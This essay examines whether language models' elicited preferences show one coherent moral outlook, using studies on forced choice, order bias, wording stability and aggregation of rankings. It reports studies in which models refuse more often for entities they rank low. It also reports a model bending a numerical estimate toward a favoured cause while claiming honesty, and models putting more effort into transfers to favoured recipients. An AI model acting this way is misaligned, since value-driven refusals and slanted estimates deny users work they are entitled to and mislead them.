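A model could score well overall even if its moral preferences were as disordered as possible. Suppose that 50 of the 500 outcomes are morally contested and are scattered through the ranking. The model flips a coin once to choose between each pair of contested outcomes, keeps to that choice, and follows one fixed ranking for every other pair. Only about 0.5 per cent of all sets of three outcomes would form cycles. Its utility-model accuracy would fall by only about half a percentage point, because fewer than 1 per cent of all pairs consist of two contested outcomes. GPT-4o's actual scores are easily compatible with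 this kind of disorder.

Mazeika and colleagues compiled a more suitable list of 150 US policy proposals on subjects such as health care, education and immigration, which are much closer to MacIntyre's example of private medicine. But they used this list to compare the models' political positions with those of politicians, and reported no accuracy or cycle probability for it.

### Tests of choices between investments

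Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested a wider set of conditions on twelve models available in June 2026. The newest were Google's Gemma 4 and Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Each question offered two investment portfolios, described only by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. For the seven open models, the researchers read the probability of each letter from the model's internal scores, so those results have no sampling error, unlike estimates from 20 repeated answers.

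When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk than the other, every model always favoured it. The models' choices were also highly transitive. The researchers took sets of three portfolios in which a model had favoured a over b and b over c, and checked whether it also favoured a over c. Random choices would pass this test half the time. Most models passed at least 95 per cent of the time, and four passed every time, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. The lowest score was 85.7 per cent, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, although Buchanan and Foster give the minimum as 95.7 per cent in their prose.

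The models did much worse on independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose someone is choosing between portfolios A and B, and a bank adds a portfolio C with a lower return and a higher risk than either. The odds of choosing A over B should stay the same, but in the tests they shifted, often considerably. Buchanan and Foster's index is 1 if the odds do not change and approaches 0 as the change grows. Scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to 0.12 for Gemma 4. A score of 0.12 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15, enough to turn a 50–50 choice into a 94–6 one.

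This condition is more demanding than coherence as Mazeika and colleagues use the term, and a model can fail it while ranking every pair consistently. According to Buchanan and Foster, the order of the portfolios stayed fairly stable but the strength of the preference did not, so the instability was visible only when two portfolios were nearly equal in value. A study that offers only two options at a time cannot detect the problem, and real moral decisions often involve more than two.

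The study includes three pairs of models from the same family, if we assume that GPT-4o mini is the smaller version of GPT-4o. They allow a rough comparison by size:

| Family | Transitivity, smaller to larger | Independence, smaller to larger |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (8 and 14 billion) | 0.957 to 0.983 | 0.644 to 0.322 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) | 0.994 to 1.000 | 0.920 to 0.763 |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 1.000 to 1.000 | 0.586 to 0.301 |

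Transitivity rises or stays the same with size, as premise 2 would predict, though it has little room to rise. Independence falls with size in all three families, but part of this decline comes from the index itself. The index depends on changes in the odds, which are larger in a model that responds more strongly to any difference in value. Buchanan and Foster estimate this responsiveness separately, and dividing by it converts the change in odds into an equivalent difference in expected return. On this rough conversion, the irrelevant portfolio shifts the comparison by nearly the same amount in both Qwen models, about 2.4 percentage points for the smaller and 2.6 for the larger. The shift falls with size for Llama, from about 4.1 points to 3.0, and rises from 1.8 points for GPT-4o mini to 4.5 for GPT-4o. These three pairs show no consistent trend in either direction.

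The high transitivity scores are little evidence about morality. A model can rank any number of portfolios consistently by subtracting a penalty for risk from the expected return, and the question gives both the risk and the expected return. There are no such numbers for equality and liberty. Buchanan and Foster could also choose the penalty by training the same Llama model further. They made it either nearly indifferent to risk or markedly averse to it, and its choices matched each target closely. Training can evidently produce consistent trade-offs at different rates, as arbitrary unification supposes, although here the researchers chose the rates deliberately.

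### Moral Machine dilemmas

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) focuses on moral conflict and also uses size itself as the measure of scale. The study covers 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, using published estimates for proprietary models. The models answered questions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that had collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. In each scenario, a self-driving car must kill one of two groups, which differ in features such as age, number, social status and whether they are crossing legally.

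Takemoto calculated how much each of nine features changed the probability that a model would spare a group, averaged over up to 10,000 scenarios. He then measured the distance between the resulting profile of the model's moral priorities and the average human profile. The distance shrank as models grew, in proportion to size to the power of −0.10, so a model with ten times as many parameters was about 21 per cent closer to the human average. Size accounted for half of the variation in distance. The relationship held after he controlled for model family, release date and whether the model reasoned at length before answering.

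Larger models therefore judge these dilemmas more as people do on average, but this is different from being coherent, and a fragmented model could match the human average better than a coherent one. Suppose that half of all people always spare the larger group and the other half ignore numbers completely. Changing a group from the smaller to the larger one raises its chance of being spared by 100 percentage points among the first half and by zero among the second, an average of 50. A model that alternated between these two outlooks from one question to the next would match that average, while a model that always spared the larger group would be 50 points away from it.

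Takemoto also observes that the distances vary less among larger models. He suggests that these models may be converging on a moral profile that reflects the diversity of their training data, or that each may be becoming more internally consistent, and he leaves the question open. Only the second explanation would support premise 2. We can't tell from the profiles which explanation is right, because an average over thousands of scenarios doesn't show whether a model applied the same priorities in each.

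## How far the method of questioning produces the coherence

Premise 2 rests on answers to one kind of question. Mazeika and colleagues gave the model two answers to choose from, averaged its responses over both orders, counted only the majority answer when scoring predictions, and used one standard wording. Each choice is defensible, but each could raise measured coherence. If this effect were stronger in more capable models, it could also produce part of the trend.

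### Forced choice

A model that must reply with only "A" or "B" can't answer "neither" or "it depends". The mathematical theory of choice allows more than one option to be chosen. In the definition that *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs and Measuring their Alignment* (2025) uses, a choice function takes a set of options and returns the chosen ones, so it can return both options if they are tied.

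The effect of forced choice on measured coherence depends on how a model breaks ties. Breaking them at random lowers its scores, whereas a fixed rule, such as favouring the outcome with more money, raises its scores on all three measures.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested what happens when a model can decline to choose. They started from Mazeika and colleagues' forced-choice result, in which GPT-4o appeared to value lives in the United States well below lives in China, and those below lives in Pakistan. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o about every pair of the same 11 countries, in both directions and three times over. One version of the question used a four-point scale, so GPT-4o had to favour one country at least slightly. The other added a midpoint labelled "No preference".

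On the four-point scale, some countries scored noticeably higher than others. On the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose the midpoint for all 55 pairs, so every country received the same score.

This is a serious problem for the claim that GPT-4o ranks people by nationality, but less of a problem for coherence, because valuing all 11 countries equally is a complete and transitive preference. The four-point result also doesn't show that forced choice produces transitivity. Khan and colleagues averaged the ratings for each country, and averages can always be ranked, even if the individual choices form cycles. Their test does show that forced choice can elicit preferences from a model that would otherwise report none.

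Mazeika and colleagues have a possible reply, since they observe that a model may deny favouring one country over another when asked outright, although its choices imply that it does. On this view, the midpoint only lets GPT-4o give the approved answer, as a biased employer might tick "no preference" on a form. One way to test this would be to make the numbers unequal. A model that values all lives equally should abandon the midpoint when choosing between one life in Japan and ten in the United States. If it still answers "No preference", it is declining to compare the two, not valuing them equally.

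### Averaging over both orders

When a model answers "A" whichever outcome comes first, averaging over both orders gives a 50–50 split. Mazeika and colleagues argue that it is correct to read this split as indifference. They think a model learns to answer "always A" or "always B" to express indifference when the format doesn't allow it to do so directly.

In one example, GPT-4o chooses between a car and $3,000, and answers "A" whichever option is listed first. It takes the money in both orders if the sum is $10,000, and the car in both orders if the sum is $1,000. The order matters only when the two are close in value. Among pairs without a clear winner, GPT-4o leaned towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned strongly towards "B".

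Their main evidence is that, across a wide range of models, utilities predicted held-out choices markedly better when the researchers averaged over both orders than when they did not. This would be expected if "always A" expresses indifference, because averaging then records the two options as tied.

But a meaningless bias towards the letter "A" would produce the same improvement. Let d be the model's preference for x over y, scaled so that the model would choose x with probability Φ(d) if order made no difference. Let b be the strength of its bias towards "A". The model then chooses x with probability Φ(d + b) when x is option A, and Φ(d − b) when x is option B. Since Φ(d − b) = 1 − Φ(b − d), the average of the two probabilities is above one half exactly when Φ(d + b) > Φ(b − d), which is when d > 0. Averaging over the two orders therefore recovers the direction of the preference, whatever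 the strength or cause of the bias.

The better fit justifies averaging, but it can't establish that "always A" means indifference. In the car example, GPT-4o might be indifferent at $3,000, or it might have a slight preference that its tendency to answer "A" overrides.

The width of the range would help show whether the model is indifferent. If GPT-4o answers "A" in both orders at $3,000 and at $4,000, it can't be exactly indifferent between the car and each sum, unless it doesn't care about the extra $1,000. Three amounts are too few to show whether such a range exists. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) describes a design that could. It uses 146 ladders, each with seven versions of an outcome, three of which progressively weaken the property that matters to the choice and three of which strengthen it. A model that answered "always A" on several neighbouring steps, while preferring each step to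 the one below, would not be expressing indifference in the sense that a utility function requires.

Mazeika and colleagues report that order effects become rare in larger models, though they persist even in the best ones. If the effects express indifference, this trend means that larger models have fewer ties between options, but if they are a bias, it may mean only that larger models are less affected by the order of the options.

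A bias can make a model look less coherent without changing its ranking. A model that always answered "A" would have a decisiveness of exactly 50 per cent, lower than the 58.7 per cent of the coin-flipping model. A weaker bias has a smaller effect, but it can still be considerable.

Suppose a model would choose x over y 69 per cent of the time if order made no difference. The majority of 20 answers would then favour x about 96 per cent of the time, if a coin flip decides any ties. If the model also has a bias that makes it answer "A" 98 per cent of the time when it values both outcomes equally, it will choose x 99 per cent of the time as option A but only 7 per cent of the time as option B. Nearly half of all batches of 20 will be exact ties, and the majority will favour x only about 72 per cent of the time. The biased model will seem to have more cycles and will be harder to predict, even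 though its preference is the same.

### Majority answers and the size of a preference

Mazeika and colleagues score each held-out prediction only by which outcome the language model preferred, so a language model could have a utility-model accuracy close to 100 per cent even if the strengths of its preferences did not fit a single scale.

A defender can fairly reply that the study defines coherence only in terms of order. But then high accuracy is no evidence that a model prefers one outcome to another by a consistent amount, and someone who wanted to know how a model trades equality against liberty would need that evidence.

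In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models directly for dollar amounts. They gave the models, which included Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5, a short description of a user's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotels. Some questions asked for the most the user would pay for a single item. Others presented two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between the two offers.

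A model's estimates of what a user would pay for two options should agree with its answer about what price change would make the user indifferent between them. Suppose the model estimates that the user would pay up to $300 for a flight that costs $220, and up to $450 for one that costs $360. The first flight leaves the user $80 better off and the second $90, so the second could cost $10 more before the user became indifferent. If the model instead answers that the second flight must become $15 cheaper, it implies that the user prefers the first flight, which contradicts its own estimates.

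For each model, Ford and colleagues asked 300 questions 15 times each and looked for the dollar values that best fitted the average answers. They divided the questions into nine groups, one for each of three user descriptions in each of three domains. For five models, no set of values fitted any of the groups to within sampling error. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6, this was true of only four groups. The typical error after fitting was 2 to 6 per cent of the listed prices for flights and apartments, and 19 to 45 per cent for hotels.

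Most of these contradictions were about the size of a preference rather than its direction. When the researchers compared the direct answer about two offers with the separate estimates for each item, the two differed significantly in 42 to 88 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model. They clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2 to 12.5 per cent. A model can evidently rank offers fairly consistently without being consistent about how much better one is than another, at least across these two kinds of question.

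This does not contradict Mazeika and colleagues, because the judgments concern what a user would want, not what the model itself chooses. A model may have only a vague idea of what a stranger would pay for a hotel room and still have definite preferences of its own. Ford and colleagues also assume that every extra dollar matters equally to the user, which would not be true of someone on a tight budget. They did not ask for choices between two options, so their results can't show whether numerical questions cause more inconsistency than such choices do. The results do show that a good score on one kind of question may not carry over to another.

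### Changes of wording and format

A ranking that depended on the exact wording of a question would hardly be a moral outlook, so Mazeika and colleagues repeated their procedure on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with five kinds of change. They translated the questions and outcomes from English into six other languages. They altered capitals, punctuation and spacing, and added typos. They rephrased the question, for example as "Which of these choices would you select?" They replaced the labels "A" and "B" with pairs such as "Red" and "Blue" or "1" and "2". Finally, they placed the question after long records of software repairs.

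The researchers fitted a new set of utilities for each variation and correlated it with the others. The correlations were high, well above the baseline from randomly drawn utilities. In the test with software records, the utilities of seven sample outcomes hardly changed as the records grew longer. The broad order of the outcomes does not depend on the letter "A" or on English, at least in these two models.

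However, the utilities in two versions can be highly correlated and still rank many pairs in opposite orders. If the utilities roughly follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r, the share of pairs reversed is arccos(r)/π. For a correlation of 0.95, this is 10 per cent, or about 12,600 of the 124,750 possible pairs. Even a correlation of 0.99 leaves about 5,600 reversed pairs.

Most of the reversals are between outcomes with similar utilities. At a correlation of 0.95, two outcomes that are one standard deviation apart in the first version swap places less than 2 per cent of the time, while two that are a tenth of a standard deviation apart swap about 41 per cent of the time. The correlation is high mainly because asteroid impacts stay near the bottom and large gifts of money stay near the top.

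Larger reversals can also go unnoticed if they affect few outcomes. Suppose 50 of the 500 outcomes are morally contested, and rewording the questions makes the model judge them by a different outlook, so their new utilities are unrelated to the old ones. If the utilities of the contested outcomes are as spread out as the rest, the correlation across all 500 will still be about 0.9. To detect such a switch, researchers would have to report the correlation for the contested outcomes separately.

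Khan and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion about stability. They examined three assumptions behind research on cultural alignment, which is how far a model's answers match the views common in a particular culture. The assumptions were that a model's alignment is stable when only the form of a question changes, that alignment on a few issues predicts alignment on others, and that a prompt can make a model adopt a given culture's outlook. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) and Mistral Large.

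The stability test used 180 questions from international opinion surveys, each with four possible answers. Reversing the order of the answers, or requesting an answer's number instead of its text, often moved a model's average answer on a scale from 0 to 1 by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between different countries' averages. The software always selected the most probable answer, so random sampling can hardly explain the shifts.

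In a less direct test, Khan and colleagues had the models compare job applicants' cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They varied the rating scale, the role assigned to the model, whether it rated letters together or separately, and whether it had to give reasons first. They tested each of these four changes on six cultural dimensions, and 13 of the 24 results were significant at the 1 per cent level. Asking for reasons produced some of the largest shifts, which matters for forced choice because a model that may answer only "A" or "B" cannot give reasons.

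Their other two assumptions bear less directly on coherence. Alignment on a few cultural dimensions predicted little about alignment on the rest, but the same was true of the survey data from human populations. When the researchers prompted the models to answer as people from 15 countries would, the models' answers differed from the human answers by an average of 6.14 times as much as different countries' answers differed from one another. A prompt refined by software reduced this ratio to 1.94. A model that imitates other cultures badly may still have consistent preferences of its own, and firm preferences might be one reason it imitates them badly.

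The two sets of stability results conflict less than they appear to. Mazeika and colleagues measured whether the overall ranking of widely different outcomes survives a change of wording, while Khan and colleagues measured whether answers to particular attitude questions stay the same. A ranking can survive even when many individual answers change. Averaging over both orders of the answer options would also cancel some of the instability that Khan and colleagues found when they reversed the options, though not the effect of asking for reasons. Khan and colleagues accept that preferences may be stable in narrower circumstances and do not claim that all such evaluations are invalid.

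### How much of the trend survives

Most of these objections concern the level of the scores. If forced choice added ten percentage points to every model's accuracy, the correlation between accuracy and capability would not change. The method can create that correlation only if more capable models respond to it differently from less capable ones.

The decline in order effects is one documented difference of this kind, but it probably cannot explain the whole trend. The pull towards "A" in the earlier example distorts the results most when two outcomes are close in value. If the model would choose x over y 93 per cent of the time without the pull, then with the pull the majority of 20 answers would still favour x about 99 per cent of the time. Because the held-out pairs included many easy comparisons, only a much stronger pull could bring accuracy close to chance. In principle, researchers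 could check this with the answers they already have, using the shares for the two orders to estimate the preference and the pull separately.

Tie-breaking is harder to assess. A more capable model has more knowledge of the outcomes and could apply a fixed rule to them more reliably, which would raise its scores even where it had no real preference. Testing this would require offering a neutral answer to models across the whole range of capability, but Khan and colleagues offered one only to GPT-4o. The evidence on wording is limited in the same way. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are both in the upper part of the original range, and the five models in the cultural study were among the strongest of their time, so neither study shows whether sensitivity to wording rises or falls with capability.

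Newer results suggest that the trend has largely levelled off. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the forced-choice procedure on seven recent models, with separate lists of outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. Average utility-model accuracy was 94.4 per cent, and the lowest of the 28 scores was 88.9 per cent. Qwen 3.5, with 9 billion parameters, averaged 93.6 per cent, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 93.4 per cent. Size makes little difference among these models, perhaps because even a small one can now interpret the questions well enough to answer them consistently.

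The policy list had the lowest average of the four, at 92.1 per cent, but this is still far above the 50 per cent or so that a model choosing at random would score. Disputes like the one over private medicine are largely about policy, so this result weakens the suspicion that models are consistent only about things like kayaks and sums of money.

Premise 2 therefore holds in a narrower sense: when the form of the question stays fixed, more capable models give answers that better fit a single order, up to a point. The fixed form is a weakness in the argument from coherence. In the example of the three school systems, the model's preferences formed a cycle because the wording determined whether it applied equality or freedom of contract. If every question has the same wording, such a model may apply the same outlook each time and appear perfectly coherent, although a different wording would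 have produced a different ranking.

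## Whether the ranking guides what models do

A model's ranking could stay the same however the questions are worded and still appear only when someone asks the model what it prefers. Premise 3 of the argument from coherence is that elicited preferences are good evidence of a model's moral outlook. But a moral outlook also shows in the advice someone gives, the requests they refuse and the care they take over their work.

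### Stating, choosing and acting

The word "preference" can refer to a statement, a choice in a questionnaire or a disposition that directs action. A shopper may tell an interviewer that she prefers fair-trade coffee and choose it over another brand on a form, but then buy whichever is cheapest. Her two answers agree, but they don't show what guides her in the shop.

Mazeika and colleagues describe their method as mainly one of stated preferences, because it asks the model directly which outcome it prefers. Even when a forced choice reveals a ranking the model would deny, the answer has no consequences, so these choices are like survey answers rather than purchases.

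A model that ranks values consistently on a questionnaire can still apply them inconsistently elsewhere. Suppose a model always ranks equal access to health care above the freedom of physicians. In one conversation, a doctor asks whether she may leave a public hospital for a private clinic, and the model says she is free to work where she likes. In another, a patient asks whether he may pay to avoid a waiting list, and the model says this would be unfair to those who can't afford it. The model has applied freedom to one case and equality to the other. Its ranking would make its questionnaire answers consistent without making the rest of its moral conduct any more so.

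### Lotteries, promotions and paintings

Mazeika and colleagues argue that larger models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions, and they offer three tests as evidence.

One test concerns lotteries, which are options with uncertain results, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100 and a 50 per cent chance of nothing. The researchers fit a utility to the lottery from the model's choices, then compare it with the expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible results weighted by their probabilities:

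U(lottery) = Σ *p*(outcome) × U(outcome).

If $100 has a utility of 1 and receiving nothing has a utility of −1, an even chance of either should have a utility of 0. A ranking alone would allow any number between −1 and 1, so this condition is more demanding than coherence. The average error falls as models become more capable, and its correlation with MMLU score is −0.87.

Mazeika and colleagues also used lotteries with no stated probabilities, so the model has to supply the chances itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 should be the average of the utilities of victory for each possible Democratic candidate, weighted by the candidate's chances. The error again falls as models become more capable, though the correlation is weaker (−0.68).

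A second test measures whether models value some states for what they lead to. It uses 20 scenarios, each with two starting states and two final ones. In one scenario, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't. If he works hard, he has a 70 per cent chance of promotion and a 30 per cent chance of burning out and leaving the company. If he doesn't, his chance of promotion is 20 per cent. If promotion is worth 1 and burnout 0, working hard should be worth 0.7 and not working hard 0.2. The researchers find the values for the two final states that best fit the model's utilities for all four states, then measure the remaining error. The error is lower in more capable models (a correlation of −0.56). When the researchers substitute unrealistic probabilities, so that hard work makes promotion less likely, the error is much higher and no longer falls with capability.

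This control doesn't fully establish that models value hard work as a means. A model that had learned to approve of hard work, whatever its results, would also rank it above idleness, so its utilities would fit the realistic probabilities better than the reversed ones.

The third test comes closest to measuring what models do. The researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which one painting a model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston, and checked whether the model named the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so in more than 60 per cent of questions, compared with 36.6 per cent for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Across models, the rate was strongly correlated with capability (0.87).

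If each question had ten possible answers, random choice would succeed only 10 per cent of the time, so 60 per cent would be a strong result. The result shows that the ranking isn't an artefact of answering "A" or "B", but the model is still answering a hypothetical question about what it would choose. A famous painting may also come first in both tests because it receives the most praise in the corpus, even if the ranking plays no part in the open-ended answer. All three tests show that a model's evaluations fit together in ways that would be useful for guiding action, but they don't show whether the evaluations do guide it.

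### Preferences as incentives

Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman tested this on seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026). The models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies were highly coherent, and the models almost always gave a higher utility to saving more members of the same group. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, an informal account of the experiment, describes most of the preferences as intuitively sensible, such as ranking elephants above cockroaches. Others were more disturbing, such as ranking atheists and Muslims far above Christians.

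The researchers then gave the models ordinary writing tasks: essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese into English. They told the model it was in a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. For each comparison, the model did the same task twice, once for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome in the bottom third. If the ranking motivated the model, the model should have written better for the outcome it ranked higher.

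Three other language models judged each pair in both orders, without access to the promised outcomes, and the majority decided. The study made 8,400 comparisons and excluded ties, which were more than half. It also tested whether other changes to the prompt could affect quality.

| Prompts compared | Wins for the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
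| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcome made no detectable difference to the quality of the writing, either overall or in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The upper end of the interval rules out more than a small average effect. The appeal for effort improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could produce better work and the judges could recognise it.

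Zhou and Ackerman checked several other explanations. A larger difference in utility between the two outcomes did not make the preferred one noticeably more likely to win, whether the outcomes were policy proposals or lives saved. Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't help either. The models could have written better essays, since the appeal for effort had easily beaten the ordinary prompt, but offering them a high-ranked outcome did not improve on that prompt.

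The paper concludes that coherent choices are not evidence of desires that motivate a model. That is reasonable for these preferences and tasks, but it concerns only one way a preference can guide action. A conscientious translator works equally hard on leaflets for a charity she admires and for one she thinks useless, though her preferences may still decide which charity she supports. Post-training rewards good work for users with all kinds of purposes, so a model might also have learned to work equally hard regardless of its preferences.

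In three of the four lists, every outcome was a rescue, so even a less preferred outcome, such as saving one life instead of a thousand, gave models little reason to write badly. The harmful outcomes did reduce quality, so models don't simply ignore the consequences of their work. However, Zhou and Ackerman chose those outcomes because post-training had probably taught models to avoid them, not because of where any model ranked them. The comparison prompt also mentioned no sponsor, so some of the decline may be a reaction to unpleasant text.

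### Advice, refusals and estimates

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute compared models' preferences with several kinds of conduct. They asked five unnamed frontier models from two companies to compare 72 entities that could receive donations. In separate conversations, they asked the models which of two entities a user should donate to. The ranking from this advice almost matched the ranking from the models' preferences, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. When the models divided a hypothetical $100,000 among 36 of the entities, the correlations with their preferences were between 0.80 and 0.91.

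This is good evidence that the ranking extends beyond questions about the model's own preferences, though perhaps not very far. Asking which charity a user should support is similar to asking which charity the model prefers. The question about pairs also included an acknowledgment that the decision was subjective, which may have led the models to apply their own preferences.

The refusals are more surprising, since nobody had asked the models to express a preference by refusing. All five refused more often when the question involved entities they ranked lower (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83). But the ranking need not be causing the refusals. If post-training teaches a model to be wary of controversial organisations, that wariness could lead it both to rank them low and to avoid discussing them.

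The connection weakened when the models had a task to perform. In one test, they answered yes-or-no questions about a passage, and correct answers would supposedly win money for a named entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the entity, one was less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. On longer, multi-step tasks, Slama and colleagues found no effect of preference. This finding largely agrees with the writing competition.

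Values can nevertheless affect answers that are supposed to be neutral. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models' estimates shifted towards the side that favoured the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million, repeatedly revised its assumptions while stating that it was being honest, and finished at 36 million, below the threshold of 40 million.

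The bet shows that a value can lead a model to answer against the user's wishes, but Betley and colleagues inferred the value from the same behaviour it was meant to explain. Another of their tests avoids this problem by asking models how much they like various leisure activities and then, in a separate conversation, asking them to pick one of two activities at random for a user who can't decide. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models tended to pick the activity they had said they preferred. In an exploratory experiment, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

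That last result seems to contradict the writing competition result. Completing a transfer or moving an estimate across a threshold directly brings about the preferred outcome, whereas a better essay only improves the chance of winning. The models and recipients also differed. Betley and colleagues do not assume that a model pursues a value in every context, and they note that many of the biases were small.

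Strategic games, in which each player's result depends on what the others do, allow a more direct comparison of moral priorities across settings. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates how much weight models give to a partner's payoff, to environmental outcomes and to inequality, first from standard questionnaires and then from play. The estimated weights on the partner and the environment were lower in the games than in the questionnaires. The drop was large for the environment, which every model appeared to care about a good deal in the questionnaires. Concern about inequality was close to zero in both.

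A model with this pattern could have perfectly transitive rankings in both its questionnaire answers and its play, but make different trade-offs in each. Zhou and Ackerman cite Xu and colleagues (2025), who found that models often endorse a position, including on ethical questions, but act inconsistently with it.

### What remains of premise 3

These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a model's evaluations are consistent with one another and whether they predict hypothetical choices. Slama and colleagues found that evaluations predict advice, but Zhou and Ackerman found that they don't act as incentives for better writing. A model could produce all these results if its ranking affected answers that directly favour one outcome over another but had little effect on how well it performed a task for someone else.

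Premise 3 does not require preferences to work as incentives. The conscientious translator has a moral outlook, and a questionnaire might describe it accurately. A model that puts equal effort into every cause is behaving consistently, so the lack of an incentive effect is not evidence of inherited fragmentation. The games are a bigger problem for the premise, because in them the trade-offs themselves seem to change with the setting. But a game may lead a model to play to win, so the change need not come from conflicting outlooks in the corpus.

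A better test would infer a model's trade-offs from practical decisions and check whether they stay the same across settings. Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, describe a suitable method. They ask a model how probable the relevant facts are and what it would decide, then calculate which weights on the possible errors would best justify its decisions. For example, if a model thinks a patient has a 20 per cent chance of having a disease and recommends treatment, it implicitly treats a missed case as at least four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

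For the dispute over private medicine, researchers could estimate the rate at which a model trades equality against liberty when it advises a doctor, a patient and a health minister in separate conversations. If the three rates agreed with each other and with the questionnaire's, premise 3 would have strong support. At present, the evidence supports it mainly for direct evaluations of outcomes and closely related advice. The argument from coherence therefore needs more than a single ranking in a questionnaire to prove that a model has a single outlook in everything it does.

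## One ordering or several combined

Premise 1 of the argument from coherence is that a model with a fragmented morality would have incoherent preferences. This is plausible because a model that switches between outlooks can contradict itself. But researchers usually ask a model each question many times and record which outcome it chooses most often. The resulting ranking is like an election result, which can be orderly even when the voters disagree about nearly everything.

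### Two mixtures of rankings

Suppose a model has absorbed three outlooks on schools and draws one at random for each answer. The options are to abolish private schools (A), keep a mixed system (B) or make all schools private (C). An egalitarian outlook ranks them A-B-C. A moderate outlook, which objects most to abolition, ranks them B-C-A. An outlook that favours private schools but considers a mixed system the worst option ranks them C-A-B. Each ranking is a latent ordering, one of several consistent rankings that may together produce the model's observed choices.

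If each outlook has a weight of one third, the model chooses as follows:

| Choice | A-B-C | B-C-A | C-A-B | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | yes | no | yes | 2/3 |
| B over C | yes | yes | no | 2/3 |
| C over A | no | yes | yes | 2/3 |

Every outlook is transitive, but the majority choices form a cycle. Condorcet described this paradox of voting in 1785, and Chawla and colleagues trace it to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) applied the idea to individuals, arguing that people who judge by many criteria can be expected to have circular preferences. Someone who compares jobs by pay, interest and location, and always takes the job that is better on two of the three, can prefer job A to B, B to C and C to A, even though each criterion gives a clear ranking.

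Premise 1 fits this case well. But suppose instead that the model has only two outlooks, the egalitarian one (A-B-C), weighted 60 per cent, and a libertarian one (C-B-A), weighted 40 per cent. They disagree about every pair, so they conflict as much as two rankings can. Yet A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 60 to 40. There is no cycle, and the single ranking A-B-C predicts every majority choice.

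The same thing happens whenever one fixed ranking has more than half the weight. The option it prefers in any pair wins more than half the answers, even if all the other rankings disagree. Because that ranking is transitive, the majority preferences are too. A cycle needs at least three rankings, each with less than half the weight.

This result assumes that the model follows the drawn ranking without error. If the dominant outlook favours x only slightly and the others strongly favour y, the model can choose y more often. If an outlook with a weight of 59 per cent leads the model to choose x over y only 55 per cent of the time, and the rest lead it to choose y 95 per cent of the time, the model will choose x in about a third of its answers.

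Fewer cycles may therefore mean that one outlook has come to dominate, not that the outlooks agree. If further training raised the egalitarian weight from one third to 60 per cent and lowered the other two to 20 per cent each, the cycle in the table would disappear, but 40 per cent of answers would still come from outlooks that reject the egalitarian ranking.

Cycles are uncommon even without a dominant ranking. If a large number of voters each picked one of the six possible rankings of three candidates at random, their majorities would form a cycle about 8.8 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if a separate coin flip decided each pair. Of 883 three-candidate contests extracted from real elections with ranked ballots, only 0.7 per cent contained a cycle. GPT-4o's rate was about 2.5 per cent.

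Premise 1 is therefore false as a general claim, though a model is still more likely to be incoherent if it has many outlooks of similar weight. So coherence is some evidence against that kind of fragmentation, but not against fragmentation into a dominant outlook and a substantial minority.

### What decisiveness rules out

A defender of the argument can reply that more capable models are also more decisive. The model with the 60–40 mixture would score about 60 per cent on decisiveness, whereas GPT-4o scored 90.3 per cent. If a model chooses x over y in 90 per cent of its answers, the latent orderings that favour y can have a combined weight of at most 10 per cent. Random errors would only lower this limit, because some of the answers for y would be mistakes.

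This is a good reply, but the limit applies to a single pair, and GPT-4o's score is an average over many. The average would be about the same if GPT-4o always chose the same option in four fifths of the pairs and chose each option half the time in the rest. Most of the published outcomes have little to do with morality, so the moral disagreements could all be among the evenly split pairs.

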